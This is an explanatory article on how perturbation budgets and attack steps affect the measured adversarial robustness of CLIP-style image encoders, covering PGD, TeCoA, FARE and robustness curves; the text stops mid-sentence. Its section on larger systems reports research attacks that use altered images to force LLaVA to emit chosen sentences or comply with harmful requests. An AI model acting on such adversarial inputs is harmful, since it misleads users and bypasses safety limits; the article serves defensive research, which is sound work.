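# How the perturbation budget and the number of attack steps change the measured robustness of vision-language image encoders

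## What does it mean to measure the robustness of an image encoder?

An image encoder is the part of a vision-language model that turns an image into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents what the image shows. The rest of the model receives only the embedding, not the pixels. An encoder is robust if its embeddings stay usable when someone makes small, deliberate changes to the image. To measure this, researchers take a set of labelled images, search for a slightly altered copy of each one that the model misclassifies, and count the images for which the search fails.

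The perturbation budget limits how much the altered image can differ from the original, and the number of attack steps sets how long the search runs. Both can change the score, so the same encoder can look strong in one paper and weak in another.

### How CLIP classifies an image

Most of this research concerns CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, and encoders derived from it. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million images and their accompanying texts from the internet. In each batch of N image-text pairs, training raised the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the N true pairs and lowered it for the N² − N false ones. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are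 at right angles. After training, a photograph of a dog and a sentence describing it have similar embeddings.

This gives a classifier with no further training. The user writes a short text for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and runs the texts through the text encoder. A new image then receives the class whose text embedding is most similar to its own. With φ for the image encoder, ψ for the text encoder and tₖ for the text of class k, the score of class k for an image x is

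s(x, k) = cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ))

and the prediction is

arg maxₖ s(x, k),

that is, the k with the highest score. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because the model needs no labelled examples of the classes. The best model of Radford and colleagues classified 76.2% of ImageNet correctly in this way. ImageNet is a standard collection of labelled photographs, and CLIP used none of its 1.28 million training examples.

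The wording of the texts has some effect on accuracy. Putting "A photo of a" before the bare class name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3%, and averaging over 80 different wordings added another 3.5%. Once the tester has chosen the wording, the text embeddings are constant, so altering the image can change the prediction only by changing the image encoder's output.

### The perturbation budget

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, state formally what an attacker is looking for. Given an image x with correct label y, an image z is adversarial if

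arg maxₖ s(z, k) ≠ y, with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε and z a valid image.

The number ε is the perturbation budget. The ℓ∞ norm, written ‖·‖∞, measures the largest change to any pixel value, so the condition means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. A pixel value here is the intensity of red, green or blue at one point. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for these encoders, has 150,528 of these values, and an attacker may change all of them at once because the budget limits only the size of each change.

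Budgets come in units of 1/255 because ordinary digital images store each intensity as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software rescales to the range from 0 to 1. One level is therefore 1/255. As Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out, such images discard any information finer than this. For a pixel value that starts at level 120, the usual budgets allow the following:

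| Budget ε | Allowed levels | Largest change, as a share of the full range |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 119 to 121 | 0.4% |
| 2/255 | 118 to 122 | 0.8% |
| 4/255 | 116 to 124 | 1.6% |

The test only makes sense if the perturbation budget is small. If the attacker could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, the answer "dog" would be correct. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of robust classifiers, therefore uses budgets at which the true label should stay the same. Schlarmann and colleagues judge changes at 2/255 completely imperceptible, and think a user paying close attention could notice them at 4/255.

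### Projected gradient descent

Attackers can't try every permitted image. Even at 1/255, where most pixel values can take three levels, the number of combinations has tens of thousands of digits. Instead, attackers choose a loss, a number that grows as the model gives less weight to the correct class, and compute its gradient, which is how the loss changes with each pixel value. The gradient's sign shows whether raising or lowering a pixel value would increase the loss.

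The attack of Goodfellow and colleagues keeps only the sign of the gradient. It moves every pixel value by the full ε, up or down, in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

xₙ₊₁ = Π( xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₙ, y)) )

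where L is the loss, ∇ₓL its gradient with respect to the image, α the step size and Π the projection. The projection brings back any value that has left the permitted region. Under an ℓ∞ budget it works on one value at a time: anything above x + ε returns to x + ε, and anything below x − ε returns to x − ε. A last clipping to the range from 0 to 1 keeps the result a valid image. PGD-10 means ten such updates. (The name has "descent" in it although the attack climbs the loss, because climbing a loss is the same as descending its negative.)

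In the earlier example of a pixel value at level 120, suppose the budget is 4/255, the step size is 3/255, and the attack starts from the unaltered image. If the gradient for this value is positive, the first step moves it to 123, which is within the permitted range of 116 to 124, so projection doesn't change it. All the other pixel values have moved too, so the attack computes a new gradient at the new image. If the gradient is still positive, the second step moves the value to 126 and projection brings it back to 124. If the gradient is now negative, the value returns to 120. Each step is three levels before projection, whether the gradient is tiny or huge. Clipping matters only near the ends of the scale. For example, a value that starts at 253 would move to 256, which the budget allows, but clipping limits it to 255, the maximum pixel value.

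A gradient shows how the loss changes only near the current image, so PGD can climb to a nearby peak and miss a higher one elsewhere within the budget. Testers guard against this with a random start, beginning the attack at a randomly chosen point within the budget instead of at the original image. With random restarts, they repeat the attack from several such points and count an image as robust only if every run fails.

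All of this requires access to the gradient, and hence to the model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines white-box access as complete knowledge of the model and its parameters. For CLIP classification, that means the encoder's weights and the class texts. Few real attackers may know this much, but Carlini and colleagues still argue for the assumption. Cryptographers have long refused to rely on an algorithm staying secret, and a model that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands a less informed one, but the reverse is not true.

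### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, as Croce and colleagues define it, is the share that it classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Because it covers every perturbation, computing it exactly under an ℓ∞ budget is NP-hard even for a network with one layer, and impractical for an encoder of CLIP's size. Testers instead run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly.

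Suppose a model classifies 700 of 1,000 test images correctly, and PGD then finds adversarial versions of 300 of those. The clean accuracy is 70% and the measured robust accuracy is 40%, since the 300 images misclassified from the start count as failures in both. A second attack might break 50 of the remaining 400 and lower the robust accuracy to 35%. It cannot raise it, because one adversarial image is enough to show that the model fails on that input. The measured value is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, since images that survived these attacks may still have adversarial versions that the attacks did not find.

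Croce and colleagues warn that a badly chosen step size or number of iterations can make a model appear more robust than it is. For this reason, many papers report results against AutoAttack, a set of four complementary attacks that run without hand-tuned step sizes. Croce and Hein (2020) designed it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*.

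### Two ways of making an encoder robust

The original CLIP encoder has almost no robustness to measure: in the tests of Schlarmann and colleagues its accuracy falls to practically zero at 2/255. Comparisons become interesting once somebody has trained an encoder to resist attack. The usual recipe goes back to Mądry and colleagues, who put attack and defence into one formula:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

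θ stands for the model's weights and δ for a perturbation within the budget. The inner maximum is the attack, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. This procedure is called adversarial fine-tuning when it is applied to a pretrained encoder, and it takes little compute. Schlarmann and colleagues needed two passes over ImageNet, about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP.

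In 2023 Mao, Geng and colleagues, in *Understanding Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced the first of the two reference methods, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training). It trains the encoder to match each attacked image z with the text of its correct class. The loss is the cross-entropy over the class scores,

L(z, y) = −log [ exp s(z, y) / Σₖ exp s(z, k) ]

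and fine-tuning minimises the largest value that this loss can take within the budget:

min over φ of Σᵢ max L(zᵢ, yᵢ), with ‖zᵢ − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The text encoder stays fixed and only the image encoder φ changes.

Schlarmann and colleagues see two weaknesses in this. The training refers only to the class texts of ImageNet, so it can distort the encoder's treatment of anything outside those classes. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of an embedding, which leaves the lengths free to drift during fine-tuning. That does no harm in zero-shot classification, but other models that take in CLIP's embeddings do use the lengths. Their own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), drops the texts and the labels altogether. It keeps a copy φ₀ of the original encoder and minimises

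L(x) = max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The loss trains the new encoder to keep its embedding of the attacked image close to the old encoder's embedding of the clean one. Since the clean image is one of the permitted z, a low loss also keeps clean embeddings near their original values. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that this protects classification too, because the cosine similarity between an image and any text changes by at most twice the distance between the old and new embeddings, divided by the length of the longer embedding. They state the result for clean images, but the inequality holds for any two vectors, so it also covers attacked images.

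The two losses also train the encoder against different attacks. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) ran both attacks on 10,000 ImageNet images. Clean images had an average similarity of 0.285 to the text of their correct class. Attacks on TeCoA's loss lowered this to 0.120, and the attacked images had a similarity of 0.597 to their clean versions. Attacks on FARE's loss moved the images much further from their clean versions, to a similarity of 0.271, but lowered the similarity to the class text only to 0.170. A zero-shot robustness test attacks the match between an image and the class texts, so it resembles TeCoA's training attack more than FARE's. Waseda and colleagues criticize FARE for this mismatch and TeCoA for overfitting to the training classes. Both methods are still standard baselines, for example in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot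 Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026).

A superscript after the name gives the training budget, the ε of the attack used in fine-tuning, in units of 1/255. FARE² and TeCoA² were trained at 2/255, and FARE⁴ and TeCoA⁴ at 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues made both versions because a larger training budget tends to lower clean accuracy. The superscript doesn't indicate the encoder's size or the budget of a later test, and FARE² may well be tested at 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues worked mainly with ViT-L/14, the larger CLIP encoder that many other models build on, while Waseda and colleagues ran their main experiments on the smaller ViT-B/16 with a training budget of 4/255.

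### Why the measurement matters

CLIP's encoder is often used inside other systems. Large vision-language models such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which answer questions about images and write captions for them, connect the encoder to a language model and keep the encoder's weights frozen. An image that fools the encoder can therefore mislead the whole system. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA at a perturbation budget of 2/255 to make it output a sentence of their choosing, and succeeded on all 25 images for each of six sentences. At the same budget, they never succeeded when they replaced the original encoder with any of the four fine-tuned ones and changed nothing else in LLaVA.

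Attacks also transfer between systems that share the encoder. Images altered to fool OpenFlamingo at 4/255 cut LLaVA's score on a standard captioning test from 115.5 to 25.5, although the two systems use different language models. Some newer vision-language models fine-tune the encoder too, so results for the frozen encoder may not hold exactly for them.

No single number describes an encoder's robustness, because a robust accuracy is meaningful only alongside the budget and attack that produced it. Carlini and colleagues say that a claim of robustness must come with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Without one, they argue, the claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. At a budget of zero, every encoder keeps its full clean accuracy. At 255/255, the attacker can replace the image with any other, so no encoder can be expected to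 stay accurate. An attack that takes no steps from the original image leaves accuracy unchanged at any budget.

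## How far does accuracy fall as the perturbation budget grows?

The original CLIP encoder loses nearly all its accuracy by a budget of 1/255. When Schlarmann and colleagues attacked the ViT-B/32 version at that budget, its average accuracy on 13 datasets dropped from 64.1% to 0.3%. Adversarially fine-tuned encoders lose accuracy more gradually, over several units of 1/255. Most lose between 5 and 25 percentage points for each additional 1/255 until their accuracy is close to zero.

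### ViT-L/14 at 2/255 and 4/255

The standard reference measurements are from 2024, when Schlarmann and colleagues tested the original CLIP and their four fine-tuned ViT-L/14 encoders on ImageNet and 13 other datasets. The 13 cover everyday objects, sketches, textures, satellite photographs, and narrower subjects such as cars, aircraft and flowers. Fine-tuning used none of the 13, so the results on them are zero-shot.

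The evaluation used 1,000 images from each dataset and two of the four attacks in AutoAttack, at 100 steps each. Both attacks are versions of PGD. One raises the cross-entropy loss, and the other raises a loss based on the gap between the scores of the correct class and a chosen wrong class. The table gives average accuracy in percent over the 13 zero-shot datasets. The last three columns are calculated from the first three.

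| Encoder | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | Points lost per 1/255, up to 2/255 | Points lost per 1/255, from 2/255 to 4/255 | Share of clean accuracy left at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 36.6 | 0.0 | 0% |
| TeCoA² | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 | 8.2 | 8.3 | 45% |
| FARE² | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 | 12.0 | 11.3 | 31% |
| TeCoA⁴ | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 59% |
| FARE⁴ | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 53% |

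FARE² has the highest clean accuracy of the four fine-tuned encoders and also the steepest curve, losing 46.5 points by 4/255. TeCoA⁴ starts 12.8 points lower and loses only 22.3. An encoder with low clean accuracy has fewer points to lose, so the share in the last column is a fairer comparison. The four encoders rank in the same order by that share, so lower clean accuracy doesn't fully explain the flatter curves of TeCoA⁴ and FARE⁴.

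Average accuracy falls at about the same rate above the encoders' training budget of 2/255 as below it. TeCoA² loses 16.4 points between 0 and 2/255 and 16.6 between 2/255 and 4/255, while FARE² loses slightly less over the second interval than the first. On ImageNet, TeCoA² loses accuracy faster above 2/255, with the rate rising from 9.0 to 12.5 points per 1/255, while the rate for FARE² rises only from 14.1 to 14.8.

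The encoder trained at a given test budget is not always the best one at that budget. At 2/255, FARE⁴ averages 2.8 points more than FARE². TeCoA² averages 1.3 points more than TeCoA⁴, though a difference that small may come from the choice of images.

### Encoders trained at 1/255

Many papers use the smaller ViT-B/32 and a training budget of 1/255, as Mao and colleagues did for TeCoA. To compare with that work, Schlarmann and colleagues tested the original TeCoA weights alongside TeCoA and FARE encoders that they had fine-tuned themselves at 1/255. Their FARE encoder's accuracy falls from 60.5% with no perturbation to 38.0% at 1/255, 20.1% at 2/255 and 2.9% at 4/255. The decline in percentage points slows after 2/255 only because so little accuracy is left. Between 2/255 and 4/255, the encoder loses 86% of its remaining accuracy.

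Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, argue that fine-tuning on ImageNet classes departs too far from the way CLIP learned. Their method, AdvFLYP, uses CLIP's own contrastive loss both to attack and to fine-tune on a million image-text pairs from the web. The full version adds penalties that keep the embeddings and predictions for attacked images close to those for clean images and to those of the original encoder. They tested on 14 datasets with AutoAttack.

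Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, also trained on ImageNet, but against attacks at several levels of generality, so that the encoder learns to match a picture of a wolf with "canine" and "mammal" as well as "wolf". They tested on 15 datasets, including ImageNet, with PGD-20. Both teams also repeated the older methods' fine-tuning for comparison. All the encoders in the next table are ViT-B/32 with a training budget of 1/255, and the figures are average accuracies in percent.

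| Encoder | Tested by | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, original weights | Schlarmann and colleagues | 50.3 | 38.2 | 27.1 | – | 9.8 |
| TeCoA | Schlarmann and colleagues | 53.1 | 38.2 | 26.6 | – | 9.6 |
| FARE | Schlarmann and colleagues | 60.5 | 38.0 | 20.1 | – | 2.9 |
| TeCoA | Xing and colleagues | 51.4 | 32.2 | 16.6 | – | 2.5 |
| FARE | Xing and colleagues | 59.5 | 21.0 | 3.4 | – | 0.1 |
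| AdvFLYP, full version | Xing and colleagues | 55.8 | 37.7 | 20.4 | – | 4.0 |
| TeCoA | Dong and colleagues | 52.6 | 38.9 | 25.4 | 14.7 | 8.4 |
| FARE | Dong and colleagues | 59.7 | 37.9 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| Hierarchical method | Dong and colleagues | 62.1 | 44.3 | 27.2 | 16.1 | 9.9 |

The new methods improve on TeCoA most at small budgets. AdvFLYP leads it by 5.6 points at 1/255 and by 1.5 points at 4/255. The hierarchical method's lead, as measured in its own paper, falls from 5.4 to 1.5 points over the same range. No encoder in the table reaches 10% accuracy at 4/255.

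Dong and colleagues tested every budget from 1/255 to 4/255 in steps of 1/255, so their results best show how accuracy falls as the budget grows. The hierarchical encoder loses 17.8, 17.2, 11.1 and 6.1 points in successive steps, which is 29%, 39%, 41% and 38% of the accuracy that remained before each step. After the first step, each further 1/255 makes the encoder fail on about two in five of the images it still got right.

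FARE results differ widely between teams, so a method's name and training budget are evidently not enough to predict its accuracy curve. Schlarmann and colleagues and Xing and colleagues start from nearly the same clean accuracy, but at 1/255 the former report 38.0% and the latter 21.0%. Results also differ on a single dataset, so the choice of datasets can't explain the gap. On STL-10, under PGD at 1/255, Xing and colleagues' FARE encoder scores 60% and Dong and colleagues' scores 84%. The cause is more likely in the training. Xing and colleagues used two attack steps during fine-tuning and Schlarmann and colleagues used ten, though nobody has isolated the effect of that difference here.

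The attacks also differ in strength. Dong and colleagues measured 7.2% accuracy for the original CLIP at 1/255 using PGD-20, while Xing and colleagues measured 0.05% using AutoAttack. The figures from Dong and colleagues are therefore probably somewhat high. The error seems small for the fine-tuned encoders at 1/255, since AutoAttack lowered the hierarchical method's robust accuracy only from 44.3% to 42.7%.

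One encoder does lose most of its accuracy just past its training budget. In tests by Xing and colleagues, TGA-ZSR, a method that trains the encoder to attend to the image regions that match the class text, scored 37.9% accuracy under PGD-10 at 1/255, compared with 33.8% for TeCoA. At 2/255 it fell to 9.3%, while TeCoA still had 17.9%. Xing and colleagues suspect that TGA-ZSR has overfitted to its training budget. Its robustness at 1/255 is also doubtful, because AutoAttack cut its accuracy to 0.07% at that budget.

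### What a larger training budget buys

The clearest test of the training budget holds everything else constant. Schlarmann and colleagues also fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 with FARE at 4/255, using the same learning rate and weight decay as for their encoder trained at 1/255. Average zero-shot accuracy changed as follows:

| Training budget | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60.5 | 20.1 | 2.9 |
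| 4/255 | 48.6 | 33.7 | 21.9 |

Training with the larger perturbation budget lowers clean accuracy by 11.9 points, but accuracy then falls more slowly under attack. Over the first 2/255, it drops by 7.5 points per 1/255, compared with 20.2 for the encoder trained with the smaller budget. The encoder trained with the larger budget is already more accurate at 2/255, so the two accuracy curves cross somewhere between 0 and 2/255. At 4/255, its accuracy is more than seven times that of the other encoder.

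Dong and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning at 2/255, 3/255 and 4/255 and tested each new encoder at the budget used to train it. The next table compares those results with those of the single encoder trained at 1/255, all under PGD-20.

| Test budget | Robust accuracy, trained at 1/255 | Robust accuracy, trained at the test budget | Clean accuracy, trained at the test budget |
|---|---|---|---|
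| 1/255 | 44.3 | 44.3 | 62.1 |
| 2/255 | 27.2 | 31.6 | 52.3 |
| 3/255 | 16.1 | 24.6 | 44.3 |
| 4/255 | 9.9 | 19.0 | 38.8 |

Training at 4/255 nearly doubles robust accuracy at that budget, but clean accuracy falls by 23.4 points. At all three larger budgets, clean accuracy falls by more than two points for each point of robust accuracy gained. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the system will receive attacked images.

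How much clean accuracy falls as the training budget grows depends on the training method. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* introduces TRAG, which penalises changes to the original CLIP embedding, most heavily in the directions that matter for matching images with texts. The paper compares ViT-B/32 encoders on 16 datasets, again with equal training and test budgets, using the same two attacks as Schlarmann and colleagues but with 20 steps each. When the training budget rises from 1/255 to 4/255, TeCoA's clean accuracy drops from 56.3% to 37.5%, while TRAG's drops from 63.7% to 54.6%. TRAG also has higher robust accuracy at 4/255, with 22.2% against TeCoA's 14.0%.

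When the training and attack budgets match, each figure comes from a different encoder, so accuracy falls more slowly across the series than it would on the robustness curve of any one encoder. In the table above, the matched series ends at 19.0%, while the curve of the encoder trained at 1/255 ends at 9.9%. Even when the training budget rises with the attack budget, TRAG's robust accuracy halves from 44.4% at 1/255 to 22.2% at 4/255.

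Learning rate and encoder size also affect accuracy, both on clean images and under attack. When Schlarmann and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold for the ViT-B/32 FARE encoder trained at 4/255, zero-shot accuracy at 4/255 rose from 21.9% to 23.8% and clean accuracy fell from 48.6% to 44.4%. A larger training budget produces the same kind of trade-off on a larger scale. Encoder size matters more. With TRAG at 2/255, ViT-B/32 falls from 59.6% on clean images to 35.1% under attack, while ViT-L/14 falls from 70.8% to 49.5%. The larger encoder starts 11 points higher and loses 3 points fewer.

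### Easy datasets and fine-grained ones

An average over 13 or 16 datasets conceals large differences between them. These are the results of Schlarmann and colleagues for FARE⁴ on ViT-L/14, in percent:

| Dataset | Classes | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | Share of clean accuracy left at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (everyday objects and animals) | 10 | 96.0 | 89.6 | 74.4 | 78% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 101 | 84.7 | 76.7 | 64.1 | 76% |
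| Oxford Pets (breeds of cat and dog) | 37 | 87.1 | 72.4 | 50.7 | 58% |
| CIFAR-10 (small images of objects and animals) | 10 | 77.7 | 57.3 | 34.6 | 45% |
| Flowers (species) | 102 | 58.1 | 31.3 | 12.5 | 22% |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 196 | 63.8 | 30.0 | 12.7 | 20% |
| FGVC Aircraft (aircraft models) | 100 | 22.0 | 8.2 | 2.6 | 12% |

At a budget of 4/255, the encoder keeps more than three quarters of its clean accuracy on STL-10, which has easily distinguished classes such as ship and cat. It keeps a fifth on cars and about an eighth on aircraft. The drop in percentage points is misleading here because it is smaller on aircraft (19.4) than on STL-10 (21.6), which would make the encoder seem more robust on aircraft.

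Accuracy tends to fall further on datasets with finer distinctions between classes, though Oxford Pets, whose classes are breeds, still keeps 58% of its accuracy. The number of classes doesn't explain the pattern, since Caltech-101 has ten times as many as CIFAR-10 and keeps a much larger share of its accuracy.

The datasets also differ in the budgets at which most of the loss occurs. On STL-10, FARE⁴ loses 6.4 points up to 2/255 and another 15.2 by 4/255. On cars, it loses 33.8 points up to 2/255 and another 17.3 by 4/255. On easy images, the correct class usually scores well above the others, so accuracy falls later, but it still falls. The full AdvFLYP encoder, which is smaller and was trained at 1/255, scores 92.1% on clean STL-10 images and, under AutoAttack, 78.5% at 1/255, 56.2% at 2/255 and 12.7% at 4/255. Its accuracy on cars is already down to 7.7% at 2/255. A mean over many datasets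 combines curves that steepen with curves that flatten, which helps to explain why the averages for ViT-L/14 look almost straight.

On some datasets, accuracy stays flat for reasons unrelated to robustness. The task in PCAM is to decide whether a tissue sample contains a tumour, so guessing gives 50%. FARE⁴ scores 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% at both 2/255 and 4/255. An encoder that gave the same answer for every image would produce the same flat curve, because no attack could change its answer. FARE² also starts at 50.0% but drops to 17.2% at 4/255. PCAM alone accounts for 2.5 of the 11.9 points by which FARE⁴ leads FARE² in average accuracy at 4/255.

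### Adversarial pre-training at scale

All the encoders discussed so far began as ordinary CLIP models and were then briefly fine-tuned on adversarial images. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead used adversarial images throughout pre-training. They trained their encoder, ΔCLIP, on DataComp-1B, a web collection of about a billion image-text pairs, with each image perturbed to match the wrong caption. To save compute, they started with images 112 pixels wide and two attack steps, then moved to 224 pixels with three steps and finally to 336 pixels with four. They kept the text encoder, which was already trained on clean data, fixed throughout.

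ΔCLIP loses accuracy much more slowly. Its ImageNet accuracy falls from 74.8% on clean images to 60.0% at 4/255, an average of 3.7 points per 1/255. In the same comparison, TeCoA⁴ falls from 74.9% to 42.5%, or 8.1 points per 1/255, and FARE⁴ falls from 70.8% to 35.4%, or 8.9 points. TeCoA⁴ and ΔCLIP have nearly the same clean accuracy, even though only TeCoA⁴ was trained on ImageNet labels.

The advantage is even larger on cars, where Wang and colleagues report about 70 points more robust accuracy than TeCoA and FARE. Fine distinctions therefore do not inevitably cause the collapse seen in fine-tuned encoders on that dataset. ΔCLIP is still weak on hard images, and its accuracy drops from 46.1% to 21.6% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because standard classifiers get them wrong.

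It is unclear how much of this comes from adversarial pre-training itself. ΔCLIP is a larger model (ViT-H/14), takes larger images and was trained on different data with partly rewritten captions. TRAG's results across encoder sizes suggest that scale alone would account for some of the gain. Wang and colleagues put the extra compute for adversarial training at 5 to 10 times that of ordinary CLIP training. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) likewise puts large-scale robust encoders into LLaVA, and compares its captions as ordinary, non-adversarial image corruption grows more severe.

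### The same budgets inside larger systems

When a language model uses the encoder's output, the size of the fall depends on the attacker's goal. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA on two captioning and two question-answering datasets, trying only to make the output worse. With FARE⁴ as the encoder, the average score fell from 65.0 to 36.2 at 2/255 and 26.3 at 4/255. It fell by 14.4 points per 1/255 up to 2/255, much more steeply than accuracy first falls in zero-shot classification, and by 5.0 points per 1/255 after that. The scores are not directly comparable with accuracies, because a single wrong detail can lower a caption's score, while a classification stays correct until another class scores higher than the right one.

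Forcing LLaVA to produce an exact sentence is far harder. At a budget of 4/255, the attack succeeded in 3 of 150 attempts against FARE² and 5 of 150 against TeCoA², and never against FARE⁴ or TeCoA⁴.

In a third experiment, Schlarmann and colleagues used altered images to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. They tested budgets up to 64/255, which is a quarter of the full pixel range and well above the usual budgets. The table shows how many of 40 harmful prompts succeeded.

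| Encoder in LLaVA | No attack | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 12 | 24 | 28 | 36 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 14 | 14 | 14 | 23 |
| FARE⁴ | 13 | 15 | 16 | 23 |

The attack gained almost nothing against either fine-tuned encoder at budgets up to 32/255, eight times the training budget. Classification accuracy does not show the same resistance, since FARE⁴ has already lost nearly half of it at 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness, because researchers are still improving attacks of this kind.

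## Why does a slightly larger budget break so many more images?

Every image that an encoder classifies correctly has a breaking point, the smallest perturbation budget at which some permitted change makes the encoder misclassify it. In CLIP-style encoders, many images have similar breaking points, so a slightly larger budget can break many of them at once. Most breaking points in ordinary encoders are below 1/255, and adversarial fine-tuning moves them near the training budget.

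### From breaking points to the robustness curve

Let r(x) be the breaking point of image x, with r(x) = 0 if the model misclassifies the image from the start. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define the robustness curve over n test images as

R(ε) = (number of images with r(x) > ε) / n.

Accuracy can never rise as the budget grows, because every change that fits within 1/255 also fits within 2/255. The accuracy lost between two budgets is the share of images whose breaking points lie between them. The slope of the curve at a given budget is therefore minus the density of breaking points there, so the curve falls fastest where many images break at similar budgets.

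Each image survives every budget below its breaking point and none above it. The curve looks smooth only because the breaking points vary from image to image. For example, when the hierarchical encoder of Dong and colleagues loses 17.2 points between 1/255 and 2/255, an average of 17.2% of the images have their measured breaking points in that interval.

Another way to get the curve is to estimate r(x) for each image with a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification instead of any harmful change within a fixed budget. The size it returns is always at least r(x), so the measured curve lies on or above the true one.

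Unlike the true curve, a measured one can also rise slightly, as it did by 0.2 points for FARE⁴ on PCAM. Schlarmann and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the whole dataset but robust accuracy on only 1,000 images, which can easily produce a difference of that size.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) measures robustness as the average size of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. If misclassified images count as zero, this average equals the area under the robustness curve. The average doesn't show whether many images break at similar perturbation sizes, which determines how much accuracy falls when the budget increases slightly.

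### A first estimate of the breaking point

The margin M is the score of the correct class minus the score of its closest rival, and the image breaks when M reaches zero. Let g be the gradient of the margin, with one entry gᵢ for each pixel value. For a small change δ,

M(x + δ) ≈ M(x) + Σᵢ gᵢ δᵢ.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately, anywhere from −ε to ε. To lower the margin as much as possible, the attacker moves a pixel value down by ε if its gradient is positive and up by ε if it is negative. Either way the margin loses ε|gᵢ|. The total loss is ε‖g‖₁, where the ℓ1 norm ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all the entries. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, derive the same expression for the increase in the loss. Setting the remaining margin to zero gives

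r(x) ≈ M(x) / ‖g‖₁.

Suppose an image has a margin of 0.10 and a gradient norm of 20, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Its estimated breaking point is 0.10 / 20 = 0.005, or about 1.3/255. At 1/255, the attack can remove 0.078 of the margin, which leaves 0.022, so the attack fails. At 2/255, it can remove 0.157, which puts the rival ahead by 0.057.

If all images had this gradient norm, a budget of 1/255 would break every image with a margin below 0.078, and a budget of 2/255 would raise that threshold to 0.157. Doubling the budget would therefore double the range of margins that the attack can overcome, even though a person can't see the increase. Halving the gradient norm would double the budget needed to break each image, so an encoder can become more robust through larger margins, smaller gradients or both.

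### Many small changes add up

In the example, a gradient norm of 20 spread over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image averages 0.00013 per value. Moving one value by 1/255 therefore changes the margin by about half a millionth. The attack lowers the margin by 0.078 only because all 150,528 changes push it in the same direction.

Random noise of the same size changes the margin far less than the attack does. If every value moves up or down by 1/255 at random, most of the effects cancel. If the gradient entries are equal in size, the typical change in the margin is smaller than the attack's by a factor of √150,528, or about 388. The change is then 0.0002, which is far too small to break this image.

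A small ℓ∞ budget can still permit a large change in ℓ2 distance, the straight-line distance between two images. Changing all d pixel values by ε gives an ℓ2 distance of ε√d. At ε = 4/255 this is about 6.1, the same distance as changing 37 pixel values from 0 to 1.

The effect of image size on fragility depends on how fast the gradient entries shrink as d grows. If each entry shrank in proportion to 1/d, the ℓ1 norm would be the same at any image size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that in common feedforward networks with freshly initialised weights, the entries shrink only as 1/√d, so the norm grows as √d. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples d and doubles the norm, which halves the estimated breaking point for a given margin.

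Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this on trained networks by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels across to 64, 128 and 256, copying pixels to do so, and training networks at each size. Gradient norms grew roughly as √d and vulnerability rose with them, while clean accuracy did not depend on size. Stronger adversarial training weakened the effect of image size and eventually removed it. On photographs that were originally 256 pixels across, adversarial training gave a better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability than shrinking the images did.

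The proofs do not cover networks with residual connections, which CLIP's vision transformers have, so the √d rule is only a rough guide for CLIP. ΔCLIP, the encoder with the slowest decline in the previous section, was trained on images up to 336 pixels wide, so an encoder can take large inputs and still be robust.

### Where the estimate fails

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same throughout the permitted region. In reality it changes from place to place, and the next term of the expansion captures this curvature:

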